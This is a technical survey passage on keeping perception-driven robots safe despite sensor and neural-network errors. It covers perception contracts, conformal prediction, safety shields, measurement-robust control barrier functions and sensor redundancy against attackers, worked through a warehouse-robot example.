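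In the first test, the robot detours to a light, then passes the nearer goal and continues to a smaller, better-lit one, even though the formula has no term for light. Suppose the warehouse robot must go through a gap where its estimated distance from a person can be at most 0.70 m. For 95% confidence, it needs a precision of at least 68. If it starts at 25 and each reading in a dim aisle has a standard error of 0.5 m, each reading adds only 4 to the precision, so the robot needs 11 readings. Under a lamp, one reading with a standard error of 0.1 m is enough. If the robot has a deadline, a detour to the lamp may be the only way to satisfy the formula.

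Han and colleagues and Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues both make the maximum-likelihood observation assumption, which is that every future reading will match its prediction. The planned precision can still be right, because in these models it depends on where the robot takes a reading and not on the result. But the estimate will differ from the plan. Suppose a robot with a standard error of 0.2 m plans to take one reading under the lamp and then pass a person at 0.65 m. After the reading, its standard error will be 0.09 m, so 0.65 m is just enough for 95% confidence. But about half the time, the new estimate will be below 0.65 m. If the robot carries out the planned moves whatever the new estimate is, its risk will be 23%, not 5%.

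The assumption also rules out plans with branches, such as "scan the label, then turn left if it shows aisle A and right if it shows aisle B". Because of it, when a search fails even with unlimited samples, Rodrigues da Silva and colleagues can conclude only that a suitable plan exists with probability below 0.5.

### Which sensors would make the task possible

Sometimes there is no plan because the robot lacks a sensor. In an earlier example, a robot that didn't know which aisle it was in might have needed 11 units of charge to find the charger, more than its battery held. When it could scan a shelf label, 6 units were enough.

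*Abstractions and sensor design in partial-information, reactive controller synthesis* (Fu, Dimitrova and Topcu, 2014) describes a systematic way to find such missing information. If the software finds no controller, it searches again as if the robot could see everything. If there is still no controller, better sensors won't help. If there is one, the software lists the facts it used to find it, such as "y is at least 2.5". Sensors that can establish these facts are enough for the task, though a smaller set might also be enough.

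The software finds the relevant facts by starting with a coarse model that contains only a few of them and treating the surroundings as an opponent. Whenever the opponent wins, the software checks whether the opponent could also win in the detailed model. If not, the software adds the important facts that the coarse model left out and tries again.

In the paper's case study, a robot must move from one room to another and stay there while avoiding two moving obstacles. It can read its y-coordinate only every other step. The software found a controller in 5.8 minutes, after 17 rounds, using 45 facts and 2,516 abstract states. None of the thresholds had more than one decimal place, and the robot didn't need one obstacle's y-coordinate. When the robot also couldn't see the obstacle in the other room, the software still found a controller, but it needed 60 facts and about 30 minutes.

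Fu and colleagues conclude that a sensor that reliably measures one decimal place would be enough. Reliability is a strong condition, because a sensor that displays one decimal place but is sometimes off by 0.1 can still put the robot on the wrong side of a threshold. Their method determines what to measure and how finely, but not how often the sensor may be wrong.

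## Can the perception system be given a specification of its own?

To plan around sensor errors, a designer needs to know how large they are. The manufacturer of a distance sensor may publish its standard error, but nobody can determine a neural network's errors from its design. Nobody can write a formula for the network's correct output either. A colour image of 240 by 320 pixels consists of 230,400 numbers, and a definition of "person" in terms of those numbers would have to cover every posture, coat and lighting condition. Software can prove that a controller responds correctly to the label *near*, but without a formula for the correct label, it can't check the label itself.

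Researchers therefore specify weaker properties of the perception system's output. A perception contract limits how far the output may be from the truth. A perception logic requires successive outputs to be consistent with one another. Conformal prediction uses past errors to bound future ones with a chosen probability.

### Perception contracts

Li, Yang and colleagues (2023), in *Refining Perception Contracts*, define a perception contract as a function M that gives a set of permitted outputs, M(x), for each true state x. It has to meet two conditions:

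- **Conformance.** In every state and environment the contract covers, the actual output is in M(x). The environment includes things like light and fog.
- **Correctness.** The controller meets its requirement even if the perception system may return any output in M(x) at each step.

If both conditions hold for every state the robot can reach, the real system meets the requirement. The designer can check the conditions on a larger set that includes all of those states, without knowing exactly which ones they are.

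Suppose the people in the warehouse stand still, and the robot gets at most 0.1 m closer to them per step. It moves only if the distance reading is at least 0.75 m. The contract is that a reading exceeds the true distance by at most 0.15 m. Whenever the robot moves, the true distance is therefore at least 0.60 m before the step and at least 0.50 m after it. This proves G ¬near for any run that starts far enough away, without modeling pixels. A tester can check the contract separately with a tape measure.

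The perception system could more easily meet a contract that allowed errors of up to 0.30 m, but the proof would fail. A limit of 0.05 m would make the proof easy, but many readings would have larger errors.

The first perception contracts were for cars that use a camera to stay in their lane, a fairly simple problem with three state variables. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (Miao, Darir and Mitra, 2026) reports that one of those studies proved correctness by program analysis but had only tests to support conformance to the contract.

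### Landing an aircraft by camera

Li and colleagues applied the method to a simulated aircraft that has to stay inside a series of shrinking boxes from 2.3 km away down to the runway. A neural network finds certain points on the runway in the camera image, and geometry turns these into an estimate of the aircraft's position and direction. Their software builds the contract from data:

1. It samples states and lighting conditions and records what the perception system returns.
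2. It fits a function that predicts the typical output for each state. This is the centre of M(x).
3. It fits a radius around the centre that covers a chosen share of the outputs.
4. It calculates the reachable set, which contains every state the aircraft could get into if each output could be anywhere in M(x).
5. If the reachable set stays inside the boxes, the proof is complete. If at some moment it is entirely outside, the software reports a counterexample. Otherwise the software divides the starting positions into smaller groups, drops the lighting conditions with the largest errors and repeats the process.

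After 12 rounds, the software had found a set of lighting conditions for which the proof worked. It excluded some conditions with normal daylight because glare from a low sun hid the runway points. At the same sun angles, it kept some darker conditions in which the sun made up for the lack of other light. A designer would have had trouble predicting this.

A second study used a simulated drone that flies through a series of gates in varying fog and light.

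| | Landing aircraft | Racing drone |
|---|---|---|
| State variables | 6 | 12 |
| Target share of outputs inside the contract | 90% | 70% |
| Share inside, in the data used to build it | 92.4% | 72.4% |
| Share inside, in simulated runs | 98.6% | 93.6% |
| Safe runs in permitted conditions | 30 of 30 | 20 of 20 |
| Unsafe runs in excluded conditions | 8 of 10 | 19 of 20 |

The contracts clearly separate good conditions from bad ones, but they don't prove that the real systems are safe. The proof requires every output to be inside the contract, and an average of 14 of the roughly 1,000 outputs in each landing were outside it. One of the 30 landings left the reachable set, which would be impossible if the contract always held. All 30 landings were safe, including that one, but this result is compatible with a failure rate of up to about 10%.

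The 90% figure also has a weakness, because it was measured on the same 40,000 samples that determined the contract. If the contract had been chosen before the samples were collected, a standard inequality would give 99.9% confidence that the true share is at most one percentage point below the measured one. With so many samples, reusing them probably makes little difference, but a separate test set would have avoided the problem.

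### Drones in fog

An error bound can vary with the system's state. In *Assuring Safety of Vision-Based Swarm Formation Control*, Hsieh, Koh and colleagues (2022) studied drones that estimate the distance to a neighbour by comparing the two drones' views of the ground. They sampled 10,000 relative positions, 2 to 20 m apart, in a simulator and found that the errors grow with distance. Their contract therefore limits the relative error. If the true distance is r, the estimate must be between r/√a and r√a, where a > 1. For a = 1.21, the estimate can exceed the true distance by up to 10%, which is 0.2 m at a distance of 2 m and 2 m at 20 m.

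The controller rounds each estimate to the nearest power of a on a logarithmic scale, which removes any error the contract permits. Hsieh and colleagues could therefore reuse an existing proof about rounded numbers to show that the drones reach their formation and keep a safe distance on the way. However, the proof assumes that the true distances are exact powers of a. If a distance is halfway between two powers, even a tiny error can change the rounded value.

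Fog makes the images harder to match. The method needs at least eight matching points, and in one foggy mountain scene it found only one. As the fog thickened, the value of a needed to cover 99% of the estimates grew faster than exponentially, until it was too large for the safety proof. The proof fails because if a is 10, for example, every distance from about 3.2 m to 32 m rounds to 10 m, and the controller can't distinguish drones that are about to collide from drones that are drifting apart.

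### Working back from a reading

A contract gives the possible readings for each true state, but a robot in operation must work backward from a reading to the possible states. If readings can be off by up to 10% of the true distance, a reading of 0.55 m means the person is between 0.50 m and 0.61 m away.

This inverse is hard to calculate for a complicated perception system, so Sun, Yang and Mitra trained a neural network to produce it (*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications*, 2023). Given an estimate, the network returns an ellipsoid that should contain the true position. Training penalises ellipsoids that miss this position and also penalises large ones, since an ellipsoid covering the whole room would always contain it.

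In one test, a real quadcopter had to find a landing pad by camera and switch off its motors inside a 10 × 10 × 5 cm box. The true position was outside the ellipsoid in fewer than 0.2% of test cases. A controller that accounted for the ellipsoid landed safely, whereas one that relied on the single estimate did not.

Miao and colleagues use an inverse contract to correct the perception system of a car that follows another car. Their network has random weights, so it gives a different answer each time it processes the same reading, and the spread of answers is the set of possible states. The software selects the riskiest state in the set, and the controller treats it as the true state. If the car ahead could be anywhere from 12 to 20 m away, the controller acts as if it were 12 m away.

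The simulations covered 54 combinations of three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. With perfect perception, all 54 runs were safe. With the real perception software, only the nine runs in clear weather were safe. The correction kept those nine safe and made 33 of the other 45 safe. Those 33 runs took on average 2.8% longer than runs with perfect perception.

In each of the 12 remaining failures, the true state was at some point outside the predicted set. This also happened for 8.8% of the test data, so some misses are to be expected. But nine of the 12 failures involved the same controller, and another controller had none. Since all three controllers used the same perception software, some probably tolerate misses better than others.

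The method also assumes that an action that is safe in the riskiest state is safe in all the others. This is true of braking for a car ahead, but not always of steering. If the controlled car might be near either edge of its lane, steering away from one edge moves it towards the other.

### Rules for consistent output

Perception logics don't need ground truth, which contracts require at least during data collection. These logics apply temporal logic to the list of objects that a detector returns for each video frame. Each object usually has an identity number, a class such as "person" and a confidence score.

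Timed quality temporal logic (TQTL) adds variables for objects to the usual temporal operators. In simplified notation, the rule that a detected person doesn't vanish between frames is

G ∀x ((class(x) = person ∧ confidence(x) ≥ 0.8) ⇒ X (class(x) = person ∧ confidence(x) ≥ 0.6)).

Suppose the warehouse robot's detector reports person 7 with a confidence of 0.92 in the first frame and 0.88 in the second, does not report person 7 in the third, and reports person 7 again in the fourth. The rule fails at the second frame. Software can find this violation in an unlabelled recording. TQTL can also store the time of a frame, so a rule can cover the next five frames, for example, instead of only the next one.

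Spatio-temporal perception logic (STPL) lets a specification refer to the position and shape of the boxes that the detector draws around objects. A designer can then require the boxes for one person in successive frames to overlap, since a person can't move far in a thirtieth of a second. This rule needs exceptions, which the designer can also specify, for boxes that touch the edge of the image, where a person may be walking out of view, and for people who step behind a shelf.

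These rules are good at catching errors that come and go, and a violation is good evidence of an error if the rule allows for real disappearances. But the rules only cover people the detector has detected, so a detector that never notices people in dark coats doesn't violate them by missing those people. It may therefore have missed many people even in a recording without violations.

### Conformal prediction

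Conformal prediction does need labelled data, but it makes no assumption about the shape of the error distribution. Suganda and Hu (2026), in *Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems*, describe the common "split" version. For the warehouse robot, it works like this:

1. Divide the labelled data into two parts. Train the perception system on one part and set the other aside for calibration.
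2. Calculate an error score for each calibration example. Only readings that are too long endanger people, so the score here is the reading minus the true distance.
3. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest. For a permitted risk δ, the bound is the score in position (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up. With 99 scores and δ = 0.05, this is position 100 × 0.95 = 95, so the bound is the 95th smallest score.
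4. During operation, treat the true distance as at least the reading minus the bound.

The 99 calibration errors and the next error make 100 in total. If the next error comes from the same source as the others, it is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so the chance that it is no larger than the 95th smallest calibration error is 95%. The formal condition is that the errors are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them wouldn't change their joint probability.

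If the errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the bound will be about 0.16 m and the robot will need a reading of about 0.66 m, the same as under the chance constraint. But conformal prediction also works when the errors don't follow a bell curve. If every reading is 5 cm too long, the scores include those 5 cm and the bound rises to about 0.21 m. Averaging more readings, by contrast, only made the robot more confident in the wrong distance.

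The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. For any one set of 99 errors, the true figure is usually between about 91% and 98%, and more data would narrow this range. Stricter bounds also need more data, with a minimum of 19 errors for a 95% bound and 1,999 for a 99.95% bound.

### A shield that covers several possible states

For a network that chooses among categories, conformal prediction returns a set of categories instead of a distance. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie and colleagues, 2025) combines these sets with a shield, which blocks unsafe actions. In the case study, an aircraft uses a camera to follow the centre line of a taxiway. A small wheeled robot stands in for the aircraft in the simulator. The model has 15 states, one for each combination of five positions and three headings, and the aircraft can go straight, left or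 right.

The conformal shield is built from an ordinary shield that assumes perfect perception. The ordinary shield allows an action if the aircraft could then keep its risk of failure over five steps below a limit of 10%, 20% or 30%. During operation, the perception network returns a set of states that should contain the true one with probability 95%, 99% or 99.5%. The conformal shield allows only actions that the ordinary shield allows in every state in the set.

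The shield can leave the aircraft with no allowed action. Suppose the aircraft is far to the left and the network can't tell whether it is pointing left or right. If it is pointing left, only a right turn keeps it on the taxiway. If it is pointing right, a right turn would rotate it too far. The shield therefore blocks every action, and the aircraft is stuck. It could take another image, stop or alert a person, but in the study the run ends there.

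Scarbro and colleagues compared the conformal shield with an ordinary shield that uses only the network's single best estimate. The conformal shield generally reduced the risk of failure. With 95% sets, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed its run more often than with the ordinary shield. With 99% and 99.5% sets, failures were even rarer, but largely because the aircraft got stuck so often, and it completed fewer runs than with the ordinary shield.

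The proven limit on the risk of a whole run applies only when perception is perfect and the aircraft starts safely and never gets stuck. If the risk at each step is at most λ, the risk over n steps is at most 1 − (1 − λ)ⁿ. With λ = 10% and 30 steps, this is 96%, so the limit is of little use unless λ is very small.

### When the average hides a bad case

A bound that holds 95% of the time overall can fail much more often in particular situations. Suppose 90% of the warehouse robot's readings come from bright aisles, where the bound fails 1% of the time, and 10% come from dark aisles, where it fails 41% of the time. The overall failure rate is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 41% = 5%, so the bound still holds 95% of the time even though the robot is dangerous in dark aisles.

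One remedy is to calculate a separate bound for each situation, a method called Mondrian conformal prediction. Suganda and Hu use it for robots that follow a leader and must keep it in view of their cameras. Errors are larger near the edge of the image, where they matter most. The software therefore groups the robot's estimates by how close they are to that edge and gives each group its own bound. In simulation, the robots stayed in formation more often and followed their target positions more accurately than with a single bound.

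The robot doesn't know the true state, so the groups are based on its estimate. The bound still holds because the calibration data are grouped the same way. But each group needs enough data of its own. If only 10 of the robot's 99 calibration errors come from dark aisles, it can't calculate a 95% bound for those aisles. The bound also holds only on average within each group, so the robot may remain unsafe around people in dark coats if the designer doesn't think to give them their own group.

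### From single readings to whole runs

As with chance constraints, splitting a 5% risk over 100 steps would require a 99.95% bound for each reading. Calibrating on whole runs is often better. The designer records 99 complete runs, takes the largest error in each, and uses the 95th smallest of these maxima as the bound. With 95% probability, no error in the next run exceeds this bound. This works even if the errors within a run share a cause, such as a dirty lens, because only the runs have to be exchangeable. The drawback is that the worst moment of a run determines the bound for every other moment.

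Geng, Waite and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical-Symbolic Verification of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Conformal Prediction*, reduce this drawback by dividing the possible states into regions. For each region, they take the largest error from each run there and calculate a bound from these maxima. They divide a total risk of 5% among the regions, so the union bound guarantees that all the bounds hold together in at least 95% of runs. A search program tries many ways of drawing the boundaries and, in one version, of dividing the risk. The search gives more weight to small bounds in regions that the system visits often or early, because early errors build up over the rest of the run.

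The method then calculates which states the system can reach if every error stays within its region's bound. One test was a standard problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get up a hill, with only a blurred camera image to show its position. The other used a model racing car that turns a corner using a laser scanner. The method is compared with an earlier one that calculates a bound for each time step instead of each region.

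| | Hill: by region | Hill: by time | Racing: by region | Racing: by time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total size of reachable sets | 4.36 | 5.51 | 2.46 m² | 2.47 m² |
| Test runs within the bounds | 95.2% | 94.2% | 97.5% | 94.6% |
| Proven distance from the wall | n/a | n/a | 20.95 cm | 19.82 cm |
| Computing time | 256 hours | 48 hours | 213 hours | 196 hours |

A smaller reachable set makes it easier to prove that the system avoids unsafe states. On the hill, the sets were 21% smaller with seven regions, although the calculation took five times as long. With only two regions, they were over 70% larger than with the time-based method. For the racing car, the sets were only 0.5% smaller, though Geng and colleagues describe the reduction as significant in both tests. The clearer gain for the car was about 1 cm more proven distance from the wall, and more of the test runs stayed within the bounds.

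### When the warehouse differs from the calibration data

All these guarantees assume that the robot will meet the same mix of conditions as in its calibration data. Li and colleagues acknowledge that perception contracts also make this assumption. Calibration can still correct for a difference between training and deployment. In the hill test, Geng and colleagues trained the network on sharp images but calibrated it on blurred ones, and the bounds held in about 95% of test runs. Those runs had the same kind of blur as the calibration data, so the test doesn't show what happens if the camera gets worse later.

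A designer can add a margin to allow for limited differences between the calibration data and the warehouse. Suppose no event is more than 3 percentage points more likely in the warehouse than in the calibration data. A 95% bound for a single reading then holds at least 92% of the time, and a designer who needs 95% can calibrate for 98%. Justifying the 3-point limit is much harder, especially for conditions nobody has seen yet.

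The robot's own behaviour can also cause a mismatch. In the taxiing study, the images came from random positions on the taxiway, but a shielded aircraft doesn't visit positions at random. Scarbro and colleagues suggest collecting new data with the shield on, recalibrating and repeating, but they leave open whether this would establish the guarantee they want. The warehouse robot has the same problem. If its bound makes it pass people at 0.8 m instead of 0.6 m, it will measure them from farther away, where its errors may be larger than the errors used to calculate the bound.

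## Can a controller keep the robot safe when its state estimate is wrong?

A bound on the perception error makes the robot safer only if the controller uses it. The controller can do this through a safety filter, which sits between the planner and the motors, checks each command and changes it if necessary. Many such filters rely on a control barrier function, as do CORE and the battery controller of Niu and colleagues.

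### The filter with perfect sensing

A control barrier function h gives each state a number, and the safe set contains every state with h ≥ 0. For the warehouse robot, h = d − 0.5, where d is the distance to the nearest person in metres. The filter permits a command only if

rate of change of h ≥ −α(h),

where α is an increasing function with α(0) = 0. The robot may approach the edge of the safe set, but ever more slowly, and at the edge h may not fall at all.

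Suppose the person stands still, the robot drives straight at them at speed v, and α(h) = h. The distance shrinks at rate v, so the condition becomes v ≤ d − 0.5. The robot may approach at up to 1 m/s when it is 1.5 m away and up to 0.1 m/s when it is 0.6 m away, and it must stop at 0.5 m. If it always drives at the highest permitted speed, a margin of 1 m shrinks to 37 cm after one second and 14 cm after two, but never reaches zero.

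The filter chooses the permitted command closest to the one the planner requested. At a distance of 1 m, it cuts a request for 0.8 m/s to 0.5 m/s but leaves a request for 0.3 m/s unchanged. For most robot models, the rate of change of h depends linearly on the command, so finding that command is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times a second.

### Adding a bound on the error

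Suppose the measured distance d̂ can be off by up to 0.1 m. A robot that treats d̂ as exact stops at a reading of 0.5 m, when the person may be only 0.4 m away. The true distance is at least d̂ − 0.1, so the safe limit is v ≤ d̂ − 0.6. The robot must stop approaching at a reading of 0.6 m, where the true distance is between 0.5 and 0.7 m. At shorter readings the limit is negative, so the robot has to back away.

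Dean, Taylor and colleagues (2020), in *Guaranteeing Safety of Learned Perception Modules via Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions*, extend this idea to other robots. If x̂ is the estimated state and u the command, their condition is

F(x̂) + G(x̂)·u − ε (L_F + L_α + L_G‖u‖) ≥ −α(h(x̂)).

- F is the rate at which h changes without any command, for example because the robot is rolling.
- G·u is the change that the command causes.
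- ε is the largest possible error in the estimate.
- L_F, L_α and L_G limit how much F, α(h) and G can change per unit of distance between two states.

The subtracted term is the most that an estimation error could change the rest of the inequality. If the ordinary condition holds at the estimated state by at least this margin, it also holds at the true state. For the warehouse robot, F is 0 and G is −1 everywhere, so L_F and L_G are 0. L_α is 1 because α(h) = d − 0.5 changes by 1 per metre. The condition is therefore −v − 0.1 ≥ −(d̂ − 0.5), which again gives v ≤ d̂ − 0.6.

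The term with ‖u‖, the size of the command, matters when the robot doesn't know the exact direction to the person. On an open floor, a position error of 0.1 m can change the direction to a person 0.5 m away by about 11 degrees. L_G is then 2 per metre, so the filter subtracts 0.2 m/s for every 1 m/s of speed. The subtraction grows with speed because driving fast is riskier when the robot might be heading in the wrong direction.

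### When no command satisfies the condition

If the motors have no limits, a suitable command exists whenever ε is smaller than ‖G‖/L_G, so that some command reliably increases h, or whenever the robot is safe enough without any command. On the open floor, ‖G‖/L_G is 1/2, so the first condition requires a position error below 0.5 m. With an error of exactly 0.5 m, no direction reliably leads away from the person. The robot can still satisfy the condition by standing still at an estimated distance of 1 m or more, but at 0.8 m no command works, including stopping.

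Motor limits can cause the same problem. A robot that can't reverse has no permitted command at a reading of 0.55 m. Stopping would be harmless if the person stood still at a true distance of 0.5 m or more, but the condition requires the robot to back away because the true distance could be 0.45 m.

The usual remedy is to add a slack variable, which lets the software break the condition at a heavy penalty. The filter then always returns a command, but Dean and colleagues acknowledge that this command may not keep the robot safe.

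### Tests on a Segway

Dean and colleagues simulated a two-wheeled Segway that had to stay nearly upright. A model trained on 800 camera images estimated its tilt and position. The Segway left the safe set with the ordinary filter but stayed inside with the robust filter at ε = 0.2. The largest error in the robust run was 0.201, slightly above ε, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover that run.

Cosner, Singletary and colleagues tested the method on a real Segway in *Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021). A Segway can't stop at once because it has to lean back before it can brake, so their software simulates a backup manoeuvre one second ahead. It permits a command only if this manoeuvre would keep the Segway inside the safe set and bring it to a state from which it can remain safe. The warehouse robot's controller must also account for stopping distance if the robot can't stop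 instantly. At 1 m/s, with brakes that slow it by 1 m/s every second, the robot needs 0.5 m to stop, so it would have to start braking at a reading of 1.1 m instead of 0.6 m.

The real Segway drove at 1 m/s towards a line it must not cross, using a camera to estimate its position. Cosner's team set ε to 0.4 m after comparing the camera's estimates with a motion-capture system. With the ordinary filter, the Segway crossed the line after 6.7 seconds, although its estimated position was still on the safe side. With the robust filter, it stayed behind the line. The guarantee also depends on constants like L_G. The team estimated some of these by sampling simulated states and taking the steepest slope they found, so the true maximum could be higher.

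### Building the filter without an error bound

The designer must know ε in advance to use the measurement-robust filter. *Safety Under State Uncertainty* (Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada, 2025) removes this requirement by requiring the ordinary condition to hold with a margin of γ₁‖G‖ + γ₂‖G‖², where the designer chooses γ₁ and γ₂. For the warehouse robot driving straight at a person, this lowers the permitted speed by γ₁ + γ₂. If γ₁ + γ₂ = 0.1, the robot again stops at a reading of 0.6 m. If the sensor error is 0.15 m, the robot may stop 0.45 m from the person.

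Nanayakkara and colleagues prove that the filter keeps the robot in the original safe set when errors are small and in a somewhat larger set when they are bigger, up to a limit. A designer can build the filter without knowing the error, but needs an error bound to know which set applies. If the motors have no limits, this kind of filter exists whenever an ordinary one does, which isn't true of the measurement-robust version. Larger values of γ₁ and γ₂ aren't always safer, because they can make the command so sensitive to the estimate that a small error changes it drastically.

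In one simulation, a robot was given a winding path that lay partly outside a corridor. The simulated errors always made the robot appear safer than it was. The ordinary filter failed at an error level of 0.1, while the robust filters kept the robot inside the corridor up to a higher threshold. With γ₁ and γ₂ both set to 2, the robot stayed near the middle of the corridor at that error level instead of following its path.

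*Safe Navigation under State Uncertainty* (Daş, Nanayakkara and colleagues, 2025) reduces this excess caution by adjusting γ₁ and γ₂ during operation. The controller samples states within the uncertainty range that the robot's positioning software reports, checks how much its command would change, and chooses γ₁ and γ₂ accordingly. Because it checks only a sample, it can miss the worst case.

They tested the method on a tracked robot that drove around two obstacles on a raised platform. With γ₁ and γ₂ set to zero, the robot fell off after 24 seconds. With fixed nonzero values, it stayed safe but deviated from its planned path for 35.8 seconds, compared with 16.6 seconds for the adjustable version. A third version reduced the margin whenever the robot was far from danger, regardless of how uncertain its position was. This worked in simulation, where the error bound was constant, but failed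 on the real robot, where the uncertainty changed over time.

### Barrier functions for beliefs

Belief barrier functions replace the fixed error bound with a probability distribution. If the belief about the distance is a bell curve with mean m and standard deviation σ, the function can be

h = m − 0.5 − 2.06σ.

Keeping h at or above 0 is then the same as meeting the 5% limit on conditional value-at-risk, which requires an estimated distance of 0.71 m if σ = 0.1 m. *Belief Space Control of Safety-Critical Systems Under State-Dependent Measurement Noise* (Walia, Black and colleagues, 2025) uses this kind of function and describes it as equivalent to a chance constraint at the same risk level. The conditional value-at-risk limit is stricter, since the chance constraint permits an estimated distance of 0.66 m.

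Between readings, the belief changes smoothly and the filter can keep h from going negative, but a new reading changes the belief suddenly. Suppose the estimated distance is 0.75 m with σ = 0.1 m, and a reading of 0.5 m arrives. The estimate drops to about 0.63 m and σ to 0.07 m. The required distance is now 0.65 m, so the belief has left the safe set before the robot could respond. A designer can add a margin to make this less likely, but can't rule it out.

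Walia's team also account for errors that grow with the measured quantity. In their simulations, readings were on average about 10% too high. Over 100 runs of a vehicle following a winding path, about 14% failed with an ordinary Kalman filter and none failed with one that modelled this error. The ordinary filter didn't account for the 10% bias, so much of the improvement may come from correcting it. The team also gave the vehicle only one reading every ten seconds to exaggerate the effect of sudden updates.

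### An unknown number of moving people

These methods assume the robot knows how many objects there are. Han, Chen and colleagues drop this assumption in *Risk-Aware Belief Control Barrier Functions over Random Finite Sets* (2026). Their software tracks the expected number of objects in each region. If Λ is the expected number in the danger zone and the objects follow a Poisson distribution, the probability that the zone is empty is e^(−Λ). To keep that probability at or above 95%, Λ must be at most ln(1/0.95), or about 0.051.

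The software represents its belief with thousands of particles, each representing a possible object. With 3,000 particles and four expected objects, each particle counts as 4/3,000 of an object, so a 5% risk limit allows at most 38 particles in the danger zone. The barrier function ignores the 38 most dangerous particles and keeps all the others outside the zone. The 5% limit applies to each moment, not to the whole run.

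New readings can again push the risk over the limit. If the limit is 5%, the designer can plan for a risk of 1% to leave room for updates. An update can then add up to 0.041 expected objects to the danger zone before the risk exceeds 5%. A person who steps out from behind a shelf right in front of the robot adds about one expected object, which is far more than this margin allows.

In three simulated scenarios with 100 runs each, the robot collided in at most 1% of runs with the belief filter, compared with 19%, 24% and 64% with a filter that used only the measured distances. That filter ignored how the obstacles were moving, so the comparison mostly shows the value of estimating their speed. A second test, in which the robot had to keep four moving objects in view, gives better evidence about the value of using beliefs because all the filters used the same particles. The belief filter failed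 in none of 100 runs at a risk level of 1% and in five at 20%. Filters that reduced the particles to one estimate per object failed in 31 or 49 runs.

Han and colleagues also tested the filter on an underwater robot with sonar. An operator steered the robot at about 0.2 m/s towards obstacles in a tank, and the filter kept it at a safe distance. A motion-capture system supplied the robot's own position, so the test covered only uncertainty about the obstacles.

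### Unfamiliar inputs

A fixed bound can be far too small when a neural network receives images unlike its training data. *ATOM-CBF* (Yun and Azizan, 2025) makes ε grow with the network's uncertainty. It calculates the largest ratio of actual error to an uncertainty score in familiar data, after removing outliers. During operation, it multiplies this ratio by the score for each new input to get ε for the measurement-robust condition. If the ratio is 0.05 m per point, a score of 2 gives an ε of 0.1 m, so the warehouse robot would stop at a reading of 0.6 m. A score of 8 gives an ε of 0.4 m, so the robot would stop at 0.9 m.

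They compared two ways to calculate the score. One measures how much several separately trained networks disagree. The other, called SCOD, uses a single network and estimates how different an input is from the training data. A simulated car with a laser scanner had learned to locate small round obstacles, but in the test it met large squares, triangles and stars. Each row shows the results of 1,000 runs:

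| Filter | Reached goal | Got stuck | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 63.6% | 18.4% | 18.0% |
| Adaptive, SCOD | 96.1% | 3.9% | 0% |
| Adaptive, several networks | 33.7% | 66.3% | 0% |

With SCOD, the true distance to the obstacle was inside the calculated error range only 21% of the time. The car avoided collisions even though the error bound was usually wrong, so the measurement-robust theorem can't explain its safety. Yun and Azizan present their results as empirical evidence, not proof.

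They also simulated a four-legged robot in fog, with its controller set to steer it towards an obstacle. The robot collided in 97 of 100 runs when using the ordinary filter and in none when using either adaptive filter. The method works only if the uncertainty score rises when the network makes a mistake. If the network confidently overlooks a person, the filter won't increase the margin.

### A bound from past runs

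Jahanshahi and Chen (2026), in *Control Barrier-Value Functions under Partial Observability*, prove a guarantee for a whole run. They use conformal prediction to bound the estimation error throughout a run with 95% probability. For each estimated state, they then calculate how well the robot can preserve its safety margin over the next five seconds against the worst disturbance. This calculation accounts for motor limits, so the filter has a permitted command everywhere in the resulting safe set. Outside that set, the filter may have no permitted command, and using slack to relax the safety constraint voids the guarantee.

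In their simulation, a vehicle that could measure only its position drove between round obstacles. They obtained an error bound of 0.074 from 500 calibration runs. They show one successful run and report that safety exceeded 95%, but give no exact figure. They assume that the error grows by at most 0.0146 per second between samples, although the permitted disturbance alone can change the velocity error by 0.1 per second. The theorem therefore doesn't strictly apply to the simulation, though the effect is small with samples every 0.02 seconds.

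As with the shielded aircraft, the filter can change the errors used to calibrate it, so Jahanshahi and Chen recalibrate with the filter switched on until the bound stops changing. In their example, however, the commands cancel out of the error equation, so the filter doesn't affect the errors. The example therefore doesn't test whether recalibration works when the filter does. The calculation also becomes much slower with each extra state variable, and this vehicle had only four.

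### Filters around learned policies

None of these filters depends on the source of the requested command, so it could come from a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and a written instruction directly into movements. The operator in the underwater test and the controller of the four-legged robot both steered towards obstacles, so their commands were at least as unsafe as such a model's are likely to be.

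The filter enforces only the constraints encoded in its barrier function. If a robot arm has to take a glass from a crowded shelf, the filter must permit contact with that glass but not with the others, so it needs data that distinguishes them. If that data comes from the same camera and image-recognition software that the learned policy uses, both may miss the same object. The policy may also keep outputting a command that the filter blocks, in which case the robot stays safe but doesn't finish the task.

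### Errors chosen by an attacker

Random errors partly cancel out, but an attacker can make every error point the same way. In Jahanshahi and Chen's example, each position reading may be off by up to 0.1 in each direction. The software averages out much of this noise, so the bound on the estimate's error is only 0.074. An attacker who adds 0.1 to every reading along one axis stays within the permitted noise but pushes the estimate's error past the bound in about a second. The 95% guarantee doesn't cover this, because the calibration runs contained no such attack.

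Because ε is a worst-case bound, the measurement-robust filter works for any error up to ε, whether random or deliberate. But an attacker who controls the only distance sensor can make it report 5 m when a person is 0.4 m away, and an ε large enough to cover that 4.6 m error would be too large to be useful.

Additional sensors can help. Suppose the warehouse robot has three distance sensors, each accurate to within 0.1 m, and the attacker controls at most one. The middle reading lies between two genuine readings or equals one of them, so it is also accurate to within 0.1 m, and the robot can keep its 0.6 m limit. With only two sensors, the robot can't tell which reading is false, but it can use the shorter one. The attacker can then make the robot stop unnecessarily but can't make it drive too close to someone.

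If an attacker controls s sensors, the robot generally needs 2s + 1 sensors that each measure a quantity to recover its true value. If different sensors measure different parts of the state, the robot must be able to work out the state after losing any 2s of them. Otherwise, two different states could produce identical readings if the attacker faked one group of s sensors in the first state and another group in the second. Redundancy helps much less if the same attack works on all the sensors at once, such as a printed picture of an empty aisle placed in front of three cameras.

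In reactive synthesis, the opponent that chooses the sensor readings can also represent an attacker. If the formula is about the true state, a winning strategy satisfies it under every attack the model permits, even though the controller sees only the readings. If the robot's movements have random outcomes, the software can instead look for the strategy most likely to succeed against the most damaging attack.

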